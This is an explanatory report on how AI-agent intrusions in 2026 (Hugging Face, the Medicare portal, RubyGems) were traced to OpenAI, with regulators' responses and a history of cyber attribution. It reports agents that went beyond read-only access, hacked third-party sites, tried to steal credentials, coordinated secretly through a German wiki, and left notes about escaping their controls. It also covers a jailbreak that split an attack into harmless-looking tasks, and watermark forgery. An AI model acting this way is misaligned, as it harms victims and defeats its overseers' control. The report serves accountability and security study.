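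Several authorities took action after OpenAI named itself on July 21, but not all of them needed the name.

| When (2026) | Who | Action | Did it depend on OpenAI's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early August | Attorneys general of 15 US states | Told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach | Yes |
| Summer onwards | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigated OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | No, it had already begun |
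| October | Australian parliamentary committee | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly, since its wider inquiry into AI had begun in August |
| November 10 | Australian government | Accepted 18 recommendations from an urgent review | Yes, OpenAI's report prompted the review |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Yes |

The state attorneys general were trying to secure evidence that only OpenAI had. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that they wanted all the records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. A preservation order addressed to nobody in particular would have been useless. The Senate also opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

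The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, could start investigating without a culprit because it was looking at a whole industry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach (NDTV Profit, *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*). In mid-October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found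 any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a "public nuisance" by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of misleading people about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The case doesn't depend on whether OpenAI meant to hack anyone, because the accusation concerns how it tested its models.

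Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, monitoring and secure test environments. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta cited 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. The changes to testing would probably still matter more than the fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

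That reply raises a real problem. If officials assumed that any unidentified rogue agent was OpenAI's, other developers would have less to fear from their own rogue agents, just as countries in the model hide behind a more aggressive one. The FTC's wider investigation is less prone to this problem than a lawsuit against a single company.

In Australia, naming OpenAI led to questions and new rules. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary committee. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said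 his company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Publicity and questioning may have encouraged these efforts before any court or regulator imposed a penalty, though both accounts come from the companies themselves.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The government has not released the findings of its own review, but the review recommended that it consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties and test models itself, but HeadTopics reports that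 the government does not expect OpenAI to face consequences for the June intrusion.

By December 2026, none of these actions had led to a publicly known penalty against OpenAI for the Hugging Face or Medicare intrusions.

The other responses depend on knowing which developer was responsible, and mandatory reporting would make that developer identify itself. But a company that expects to be punished if it reports has a reason to keep quiet, especially if nobody else is likely to trace the attack to it. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. This weakens the punishment but improves the chance of learning who was responsible, and it can only work for intrusions that the company has noticed.

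## How is an attack traced to a particular model or account?

A developer can report an intrusion by its agents only if it knows they were responsible, and it may not know this even when it has the logs. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents misused RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to two people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times, OpenAI's staff realised this only after outside researchers had worked it out. Tracing an attack usually means matching records from several organisations, and each may need a lead from another to know where to look.

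### Three sets of records

The victim has records of logins, network connections and commands on its own machines, along with any files the intruder left behind. The model's provider has the prompts, the model's outputs and a record of which account made the requests. The host, whose machines ran the agent's software, has billing records and logs of which customer used which machine and address at a given time.

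In the Rotterdam example, the parcel company has a timestamped record of every command the intruder ran. An agent's model writes a command before the agent's software runs it, so the same text should appear in the California vendor's logs a moment earlier. The server's response, such as an error message or a list of files, should appear in the next prompt. Searching the logs for an unusual string, such as the name of the customer database, may be enough to find the session.

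If the company can supply only the times of the commands, the vendor needs several of them. Suppose a million unrelated sessions were running that night, and each had a 1% chance of producing a command in the same second as any given command in Rotterdam. Matching one command leaves about 10,000 unrelated sessions, matching three leaves about one, and matching five will almost certainly leave none. This assumes that the coincidences are independent and that the two companies' clocks agree. If one clock is a minute off, the search could miss the right session.

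The session leads to an API key and an account. The vendor also knows the requests' IP address, which leads to the cloud company in Virginia, but each of these matches proves only a limited amount.

| Match | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's log and a provider's session contain the same commands at the same times | That session produced the attack | Whether anyone asked for it |
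| The session used a certain API key | Which account the provider charged | Whether the account holder or a thief used the key |
| The account has a customer's name and payment details | Whose details the provider has on file | Whether they are genuine, and who was at the keyboard |
| The requests came from a machine at a certain host | Which customer rented the machine | Whether an intruder had taken it over |
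| The session log names the model | Which model wrote the commands | Who was operating it |

Tracing an attack to an account or a model does not identify the person or operator behind it. Thousands of customers may be using the same model at once, so identifying the model mainly helps investigators work out which companies to ask.

The prompts can also help explain why an attack happened. If the log shows that the Toronto agency told its agent only to collect competitors' prices, that supports the agency's claim that the agent exceeded its task. If it shows that an employee asked for the parcel company's customer list, that contradicts the claim.

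The parcel company normally cannot demand another company's customer records. It can send its own log to the vendor and ask for a search, but getting the customer's name may take the police or a court order. It also has to guess the right vendor or ask all of them. It has to ask soon, because vendors commonly delete prompts after some weeks and agree not to store them at all for some business customers. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI made the match only because each had found the same stolen credentials and storage account.

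### GTG-1002 started from the provider's logs

Sometimes the provider notices an attack before the victims do. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes one such case. Anthropic detected suspicious use of its Claude models in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Claude had not gone rogue, because people chose the targets.

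They had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless, and had got Claude to carry them out by presenting the work as a security firm's legitimate test. A prompt can therefore misrepresent the operator's purpose, and a provider may discover the real one only by examining many requests together.

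The logs helped Anthropic find victims, but they recorded what Claude wrote, which was not always true. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. A provider that believed such output might warn an organisation about a break-in that had failed. Providers usually need evidence from the victim to find out whether an intrusion succeeded.

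Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and stated with high confidence that it was Chinese and state-sponsored. Its public report did not set out the evidence for this, and contained no addresses, account details or technical links to earlier campaigns that an outsider could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for including no indicators of compromise. Without them, other companies could not search their own logs for the same intruder or compare GTG-1002 with groups they already tracked. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

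Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, since an attacker who sees its addresses published can abandon them. It may also have shared more with the authorities than with the public. But readers have to take the link to the Chinese state on trust. The bans don't raise this problem, because Anthropic only had to establish that the accounts were being misused, and it had their prompts.

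### Identifying OpenAI's agents without its logs

In 2026, outside researchers linked several incidents to OpenAI without access to its records. Members of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, studied about 17,000 edits that agents appeared to have made to DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers. The agents, which were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, used the wiki to exchange answers to timed research tasks.

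*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents three pieces of evidence linking the edits to OpenAI. Many agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have typed. 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to its web-page reading tool. An impostor would find it hard to send traffic from those addresses directly, although any ChatGPT user can ask the tool to open a page.

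These clues are stronger evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models than that OpenAI operated them. An outside customer could have run the same models on rented Azure machines. The researchers argued against this partly because the agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, a scale that would have been expensive for a customer. They also could not find the tasks in any public test, and they thought the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial models would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

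They also found that 13 addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on June 21, the day before the agents stopped posting. This suggests that OpenAI's staff found the agents and stopped them. It is weaker evidence that the agents were OpenAI's own, because staff investigating a misbehaving customer might also have looked at the wiki and closed that customer's account. The case for an internal test depends more on the other evidence.

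OpenAI at first did not call the incident a hack or confirm that the agents were its own, according to ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026). It had confirmed that they were by September 12, when Simon Willison wrote about the wiki again.

The May activity at Hugging Face was discovered in a similar way. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the evidence of the two hijacked user accounts, which the agents appear to have used from May 13 to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who examined the evidence thought the agents were mapping or testing the network for a way in. They found no sign that the agents had succeeded.

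The Straits Times reports that two outside experts supported the attribution. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, thought the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, one of the researchers who had attributed the wiki edits to OpenAI, agreed. Their support makes the attribution more credible, but both compared the activity with earlier cases, so an error in those cases could have carried over.

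OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged. He did not deny that the agents were OpenAI's. The company's August report had mentioned the theft of a user's credential to reach a biology-related file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. Hugging Face did not comment. Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the finding fits OpenAI's timeline, in which an agent left the first message for other agents on an internal server on May 12.

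### What happened at RubyGems?

On May 12, RubyGems stopped accepting new users because somebody was flooding it with packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody yet knew who was behind the attack. Existing users could still publish and install packages, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack had not compromised the packages already on the site. RubyGems could close registration without identifying a suspect, but doing so also turned away legitimate new users until registration reopened on May 16.

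The name came on September 11, from Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They credited Wiedermann-Moeller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded the packages. Their evidence came from the packages themselves, which were public:

- A detector of AI-written text rated a sample of the packages as entirely AI-generated. This does not identify OpenAI, and people also publish code that an AI wrote for them.
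- Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author. Anyone could have chosen these names, although they would be a strange disguise for an attacker who never drew attention to them.
- The packages resembled the agents' activity on the wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two groups of agents had accessed 49 of the same files and fetched web pages by the same methods. One outside service that the wiki agents used heavily appeared in 1,397 packages.

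Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki case the most convincing evidence. A shared tool would prove little by itself, because many agents use the same public services. Together with the shared files and the names, the tool ties the packages to agents whose operator had already come forward, which is operational attribution.

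OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement to the Wall Street Journal the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* adds that OpenAI had asked the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. The agents made a documentation service connected with RubyGems run code from their packages, and used it to fetch pages from British council websites.

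They also tried to steal other users' API keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not discover until July. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes the researchers as saying that the method could have worked in certain conditions. RubyGems found no evidence that anybody had stolen keys this way, but the researchers could not rule it out. (TechRadar credits their report to RubyGems itself, which makes an outside finding look like the victim's own.)

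Mend.io, a company that helps protect RubyGems, had published its own account in May, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, which is probably about the same episode. The dates match, and both accounts describe a pause in registration, requests to British government sites and attempts to exploit RubyGems itself. Both also mention Maciej Mensfeld, an engineer who worked for Mend.io and belonged to the RubyGems security team. However, their counts are very different.

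| Source | Number of packages |
|---|---|
| Socket, a security firm, for what it called GemStuffer | 155 |
| RubyGems maintainers | More than 500 removed |
| Kitts and colleagues | More than 2,000 on May 11 and 12 |
| Mend.io | Tens of thousands |

Corgea, a security company, described GemStuffer and the flood of junk packages as two separate reports. The researchers could have counted different parts of one campaign, or counted packages at different stages of the clean-up. Someone else could also have exploited the same weakness in the registration system during those two days. Mend.io describes many of the packages as empty placeholders, which would reveal little about who made them. OpenAI's statement gives no number. It is therefore well established that OpenAI's agents misused RubyGems in May, but not that they uploaded everything Mend.io counted.

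Mend.io thought the consistent choice of government sites showed that "someone planned this". If OpenAI's explanation is right, the agents were looking up council documents for office work, and no person had planned an attack on RubyGems. Mend.io correctly noticed that the packages belonged together, but in that case it misjudged the motive. When the researchers named OpenAI four months later, RubyGems still could not confirm that automated agents were responsible. It told reporters that it tries to stop abuse whether people or automated tools are behind it, according to Infobae's *La IA vuelve a atacar* (2026).

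Willison saw two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence, both bad. Either OpenAI had failed to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had known and decided not to tell RubyGems. The Straits Times' two sources support the first explanation. Their account is plausible because a provider with millions of sessions needs something to search for, and RubyGems had no reason to send its traces to OpenAI. The outside researchers could identify whose agents had carried out the attack, but they could not tell why the agents had chosen that method because they could not see the agents' written reasoning.

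### How accurate are the technical aids?

One proposed way to make such matches easier is to recognise a model by its style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and it often still worked after another model had reworded or translated the text. *LLMmap*, developed by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, instead sends a model chosen questions and identifies it from the replies. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges.

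Both methods are harder to use in an attack, because the victim may have only short commands to analyze and the intruder's agent does not have to answer questions. They also rely on comparing a model with examples that the investigators already have. The main attacker at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so a program trained on public models could at best have labeled it "unknown" and might have attributed it to the wrong company.

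Even an accurate test for a particular model produces many false matches when that model is behind few of the attacks. Suppose a model is behind one attack in 1,000, and the test correctly flags 97% of its attacks but also wrongly flags 1% of other attacks. Out of 100,000 attacks, the test will correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its matches will be right. Investigators could use such a match to decide which provider to ask first, but not to accuse anybody.

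Watermarks are deliberate patterns that a provider adds to a model's output. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the model slightly favours green. If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green. A checker with the key counts the green tokens, *g*, among a total of *T* and calculates:

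z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

In a text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones, z is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would score that high. The same researchers later found that, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, a checker needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark after people had paraphrased the text.

Intruders' commands are often much shorter than that. Code also leaves less room for a watermark than prose does, because changing a word in a command may stop it from working. Forgery is a more serious problem for attribution. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn to imitate or remove several watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. A forged watermark would direct suspicion at an innocent provider. Even a genuine watermark normally identifies only the model,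 not the account, because all the model's customers receive text with the same pattern.

Agent identifiers are meant to point to a particular running copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares them to the registration of an individual aircraft, as opposed to its model. A website that an agent visits could look up the identifier and learn whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. In Rotterdam, this might have led the parcel company straight to the agency in Toronto. But nobody has tried the proposal on real intrusions, so its accuracy hasn't been measured. It would work best for agents whose operators want to be found. An attacker could leave the identifier out, and it might be lost if the attack passed through a bystander's server. Someone could also copy another agent's identifier unless the provider signs it cryptographically.

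Providers can also check who their customers are. OpenAI, for example, has asked some organisations for a government-issued identity document before giving them access to its most advanced models. No good figures exist on how often such checks at AI companies catch a false identity, but identity checks have been poor in a comparable business, setting up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and wrote to such firms around the world. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all.

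Even a perfect identity check would identify only the person who opened the account, not a thief using its key. The checks would also not have helped in the wiki, RubyGems or Hugging Face cases, where the agents were OpenAI's own.

### Why private copies leave no provider log

A provider has a log because its servers receive and record each prompt. Model weights don't keep records themselves, so any logging depends on the software that loads them. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the prompts and outputs never leave that computer, and the developer does not learn that anyone is using the model.

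The site that distributed the weights may have a record of the download. For a popular model, this could be one of many thousands, and people can also share copies without using the site. The user can switch off a watermark that the software adds while choosing each token, or retrain the model to change its style. If investigators do recognise the model, they have identified its developer, who may know nothing about the attack.

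When someone runs a private copy of a model on rented hardware, the host still has some evidence, such as the customer's name, payments and the hours when the machine was busy, though probably not the prompts. If the agency in Toronto had run the Paris laboratory's model on a computer in its own office, the only record of what it had told the agent would have been on that computer. Investigators would have had to find the agency before they could read that record.

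## Is attribution hard, or mainly slow and political?

In well-known cases, victims have waited from a few days to more than two years for somebody to name the attacker. During that time, investigators may still be looking for evidence, a government may know the answer but prefer not to publish it, or nobody may have noticed the attack. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes to the delay.

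### Three explanations for the wait

Pessimists think the internet's design makes attribution hard. Attackers can fake an address or use someone else's machine, and the trail may cross several countries. Rid and Buchanan found this view throughout the literature. One book they cite calls attribution perhaps the most difficult problem in the field, and they link Mike McConnell, a former US director of national intelligence, with the idea that only a technical redesign of the internet could fully solve it. Pessimists also tend to assume that a case is either solved or lost, and that it is lost when the trail ends at a false address or a scrambled log.

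Rid and Buchanan think attribution is a matter of degree. It gets better with skilled staff and more time, and worse against a careful attacker. Governments spend more on investigating attacks that do more damage, and a company may not investigate a seemingly harmless intrusion at all. Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic because attackers reliably make mistakes and an investigator may need only one. But they warn that a political crisis can move faster than an investigation.

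In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) observe that investigators have already attributed much of the significant cyber activity, and they examine what a government does next. It can tell the public, confront the attacker privately, or keep the finding to itself and a few partners. Its choice depends on the intelligence behind the finding, how serious the incident was, its relations with other countries, and what it is prepared to do afterwards. Egloff and Smeets argue that more public attribution is not always better.

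The last two views overlap, since Rid and Buchanan also say that attribution depends on political stakes. They differ mainly on whether detective work or politics takes up most of the time. We would expect governments to name an attacker soon after identifying it if detective work is the main delay, and long after if politics is.

### From attack to accusation

The table gives the dates for eight cases. For the attacks by states, most dates of private identification come from anonymous American officials who spoke to the Washington Post, so the real dates may be earlier.

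| Case | Attack | Private identification | Public naming | Time from attack to naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014, when the damage appeared | Not known | December 19, 2014, by the FBI | 25 days |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | By June 14, 2017 | December 18, 2017, by the US | 220 days |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | By November 2017 | July 1, 2017, by Ukraine; February 15, 2018, by Britain and the US | 4 days; 233 days |
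| Winter Olympics | February 9, 2018 | By February 24, 2018 | October 19, 2020, by Britain and the US | 983 days |
| SolarWinds | From March 2020, discovered in December | By mid-December 2020 | April 15, 2021, by the US | About 13 months |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12, 2026 | September 24, 2026, by Australia | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026, by OpenAI | 10 days |
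| Three organisations breached by Claude models | From April 2026 | Not known | July 30, 2026, by Anthropic | Up to 4 months |

WannaCry and the Winter Olympics attack fit the political explanation best. The US National Security Agency linked WannaCry to North Korea about a month after the attack, but with only moderate confidence. The White House publicly blamed North Korea six months later, though officials may have spent some of that time looking for better evidence.

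NotPetya was destructive software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Ukraine blamed Russia within four days, but Britain and the United States took almost eight months. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces and had little to lose by accusing Moscow. It may also have been willing to speak on weaker evidence. By November, about three months before the United States publicly blamed Russia, the CIA had high confidence that Russian military intelligence was responsible.

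In the SolarWinds case, by contrast, detecting the attack took more than twice as long as attributing it. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software, and nobody noticed for about nine months. The security firm FireEye then found the code while investigating a break-in on its own network. American agencies called the operation likely Russian on January 5, 2021, and named the intelligence service responsible in April.

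The Sony hack shows that a government can attribute an attack quickly when it wants to. The FBI named North Korea in less than a month, but it withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, and a number of security specialists did not believe the finding. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), treats reaching a finding and persuading an audience as separate challenges. By withholding evidence, the FBI made it harder to persuade people that its finding was right.

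Governments can take months to publicly name culprits they have already identified. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the international chemical weapons watchdog. The Netherlands expelled them at once but didn't tell the public until 174 days later. It may have used the time to examine the equipment and coordinate with its allies, who made their own announcements the same day it did.

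Sometimes the victim never publicly accuses the suspect. Intruders stole tens of millions of sensitive personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and many people believed China was responsible. Davis and colleagues noted in 2017 that the US government had still not publicly accused China.

### The cases nobody solved

The table includes only attacks that were eventually attributed, because the others have no attribution date to enter. This makes attribution look more successful than it is. If investigators solved 20 of 100 attacks, each in a month, and never solved the other 80, a table of solved cases would show an average of one month, even though a victim had only a one in five chance of learning who was responsible.

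The selected cases are also famous, so they received more attention and money than most victims could expect. An undetected attack would not appear even on a list of unsolved cases. The table therefore cannot refute the pessimists, but it shows that attribution was possible in several difficult cases, if the public findings were right.

The starting dates are uncertain too. Sony's intruders were in its network well before the damage appeared. Three days after OpenAI named itself in July 2026, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, so outsiders could not yet tell how long identification had taken. Dubach records that Hugging Face later corrected its own account of how long the campaign lasted.

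### False clues at the Winter Olympics

Attackers can also plant evidence. The Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, taking down the Games' website, wireless network and ticketing. Analysts soon found similarities to the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and others found code fragments that they associated with Chinese groups.

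The best clue seemed to be a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, listing the tools used to build it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this record in Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in a Lazarus program. To an analyst who checked no further, the match would have looked like strong evidence that Lazarus made Olympic Destroyer.

Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the file. The record listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program itself showed signs of a much newer version. They could not both be genuine, so somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program. Forging the record had been easy, but the attackers had not changed the rest of the file to match. Kaspersky announced this on March 8, about four weeks after the attack.

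Exposing the forgery weakened the case against North Korea but did not show who was responsible. Michael Matonis, a researcher at FireEye, started from an infected document connected with the attack, found similar documents, and traced the servers they contacted. One domain had also appeared in the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems, which American officials attributed to Russian military intelligence.

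The deception probably delayed outside analysts by weeks. American officials were privately blaming Russia by February 24, but they didn't accuse it publicly for another two years and eight months. The first weeks could still have been dangerous, because a government in a hurry to retaliate would have had convincing false evidence against North Korea, whose leader's sister was in the stadium. There may also have been perfect forgeries that are missing from the record because everyone still believes them.

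The case supports Rid and Buchanan's view more than the pessimists'. A sophisticated attacker made attribution slower and less certain, but investigators overcame this by cross-checking several kinds of evidence.

### Why a government might publish, or not

A public accusation can reveal investigators' sources and methods, and it can warn an intruder to leave. Rid and Buchanan write that the operators of the Careto spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. The group that Mandiant called APT1 stopped for 41 days after its exposure and took almost 160 days to return to normal activity.

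Two other campaigns disappeared after Kaspersky described them without naming a suspect or even a country. Publishing the technical traces seems to have been enough to disrupt the attackers, although they may have come back with different tools.

Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which concluded that exposure interrupted similar attacks but did not deter them. A government may therefore find an accusation more useful for delaying an attacker than for deterring one.

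Patching does not require knowing the culprit, but a name can speed it up. Anne Neuberger, then head of the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, explained that administrators have more flaws to fix than they have time for, so they fix a flaw sooner when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it.

Governments can also hint at who they blame. In October 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, discussed Iran's activities. The press understood him to be blaming Iran, although he had presented no evidence linking Iran to the attack. Such a hint protects sources and leaves room for diplomacy, but it gives other countries little reason to join in sanctions.

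### In 2026 the developer already had the evidence

The AI cases needed much less detective work once somebody looked in the right place. In the Hugging Face case, eight of the ten days passed before the alert on OpenAI's own network, and only two between the alert and the public announcement. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts to the public announcement. OpenAI dates its private warning to July 20.)

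The Medicare intrusion has a more detailed public record. In November 2026 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* is a reconstruction based on them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time.

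OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, and the government told the public on September 24. Of the 97 days between the intrusion and public disclosure, up to 54 passed before OpenAI found the intrusion, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and another 14 before the public heard.

The longest part of the delay came before anyone noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it after only about three weeks of searching the records of billions of agent runs, a review that began after the Hugging Face incident. Services Australia had not detected anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach. Without the Hugging Face incident, this case might still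 be missing from the table.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the next delay by saying it had been validating and investigating the facts. A company should check before telling a government that it has been hacked, but OpenAI's checks did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but its later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

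Services Australia could also have acted on an earlier warning about the flaw, even without a full explanation of the agent's behaviour. It took the portal offline on September 15, a day before Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI for more context. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

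The last two weeks involved both administration and politics. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. By then a minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. This is the kind of decision Egloff and Smeets describe, but it delayed the announcement by days instead of months.

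Knowing whose agent it was did not establish what it had done elsewhere. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister described activity at three other Australian sites as apparently "entirely normal". But OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system at one of those sites, and had tried and failed to get around access controls at another.

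Anthropic's case also came to light through the developer. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Anthropic both developed and operated the models, so it had records that the victims lacked.

In cases like these, the developer has the best evidence and will also take the blame, so it may stay silent to protect itself. A government that stays silent about a foreign attack may instead be protecting a source or a diplomatic relationship. Outside researchers can sometimes speak up when the developer doesn't, as they did four months after the RubyGems attack, but only if the agents left enough traces in public.

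### An AI without a log

This would take longer if the AI were running on stolen weights or an open-weight model, because the developer would have no log to search. Investigators would have to start from the victim's machines, as they do with human attackers.

Investigators might have less evidence to work with if the culprit is an AI. The evidence that Rid and Buchanan describe comes largely from people's habits and mistakes, such as office hours, reused aliases and a photo album. An AI agent can work at any hour and has no personal photos to find. Intelligence agencies often solve difficult cases by intercepting conversations among the people who ordered an operation, but there would be no such conversations if the AI were acting on its own.

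An agent would still leave clues, as OpenAI's agents did at RubyGems, and whoever hosts the model might have billing records. These could lead investigators to a machine even if they never learned how the AI got there.

False clues could also become easier to plant. The makers of Olympic Destroyer had to study another group's tools to imitate them, while a language model may already have learned about those tools from published reports. A model might also leave traces like those of a known group by accident, for example by copying a method from a public report on Lazarus. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

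The pessimists' case is therefore stronger for an AI of this kind than for the incidents of 2026. Investigators might find the machines and identify the model, then discover that no person planned the attack. They would still have to determine who was careless with the weights or the hardware, which is harder to do from technical evidence.

### Would an independent body help?

Davis and colleagues propose a permanent international organisation of companies, researchers and other non-state parties that would investigate major cyberattacks. It would publish its findings, state how confident it was in them, and release its evidence for others to check, but it would leave any punishment to others.

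Governments would not be formal members of the proposed attribution body. Davis and colleagues argue that officials often accuse others for political reasons and withhold evidence to protect their sources, so the public has little basis for believing them. Investigators also lack a standard way to assess evidence and express confidence, and they use different names for the same hacking groups. A body with consistent methods and a record of being right might have persuaded some of those who doubted the FBI's attribution of the Sony hack.

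Private investigators have shown that they can do much of the work of attribution. Rid and Buchanan found that companies published the most useful public reports on attribution, and that several firms working separately on Stuxnet together explained more of it than any one of them had. But they think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Davis and colleagues accept that their proposed organisation would fail in some cases without government intelligence, so it suits attacks that leave good technical evidence.

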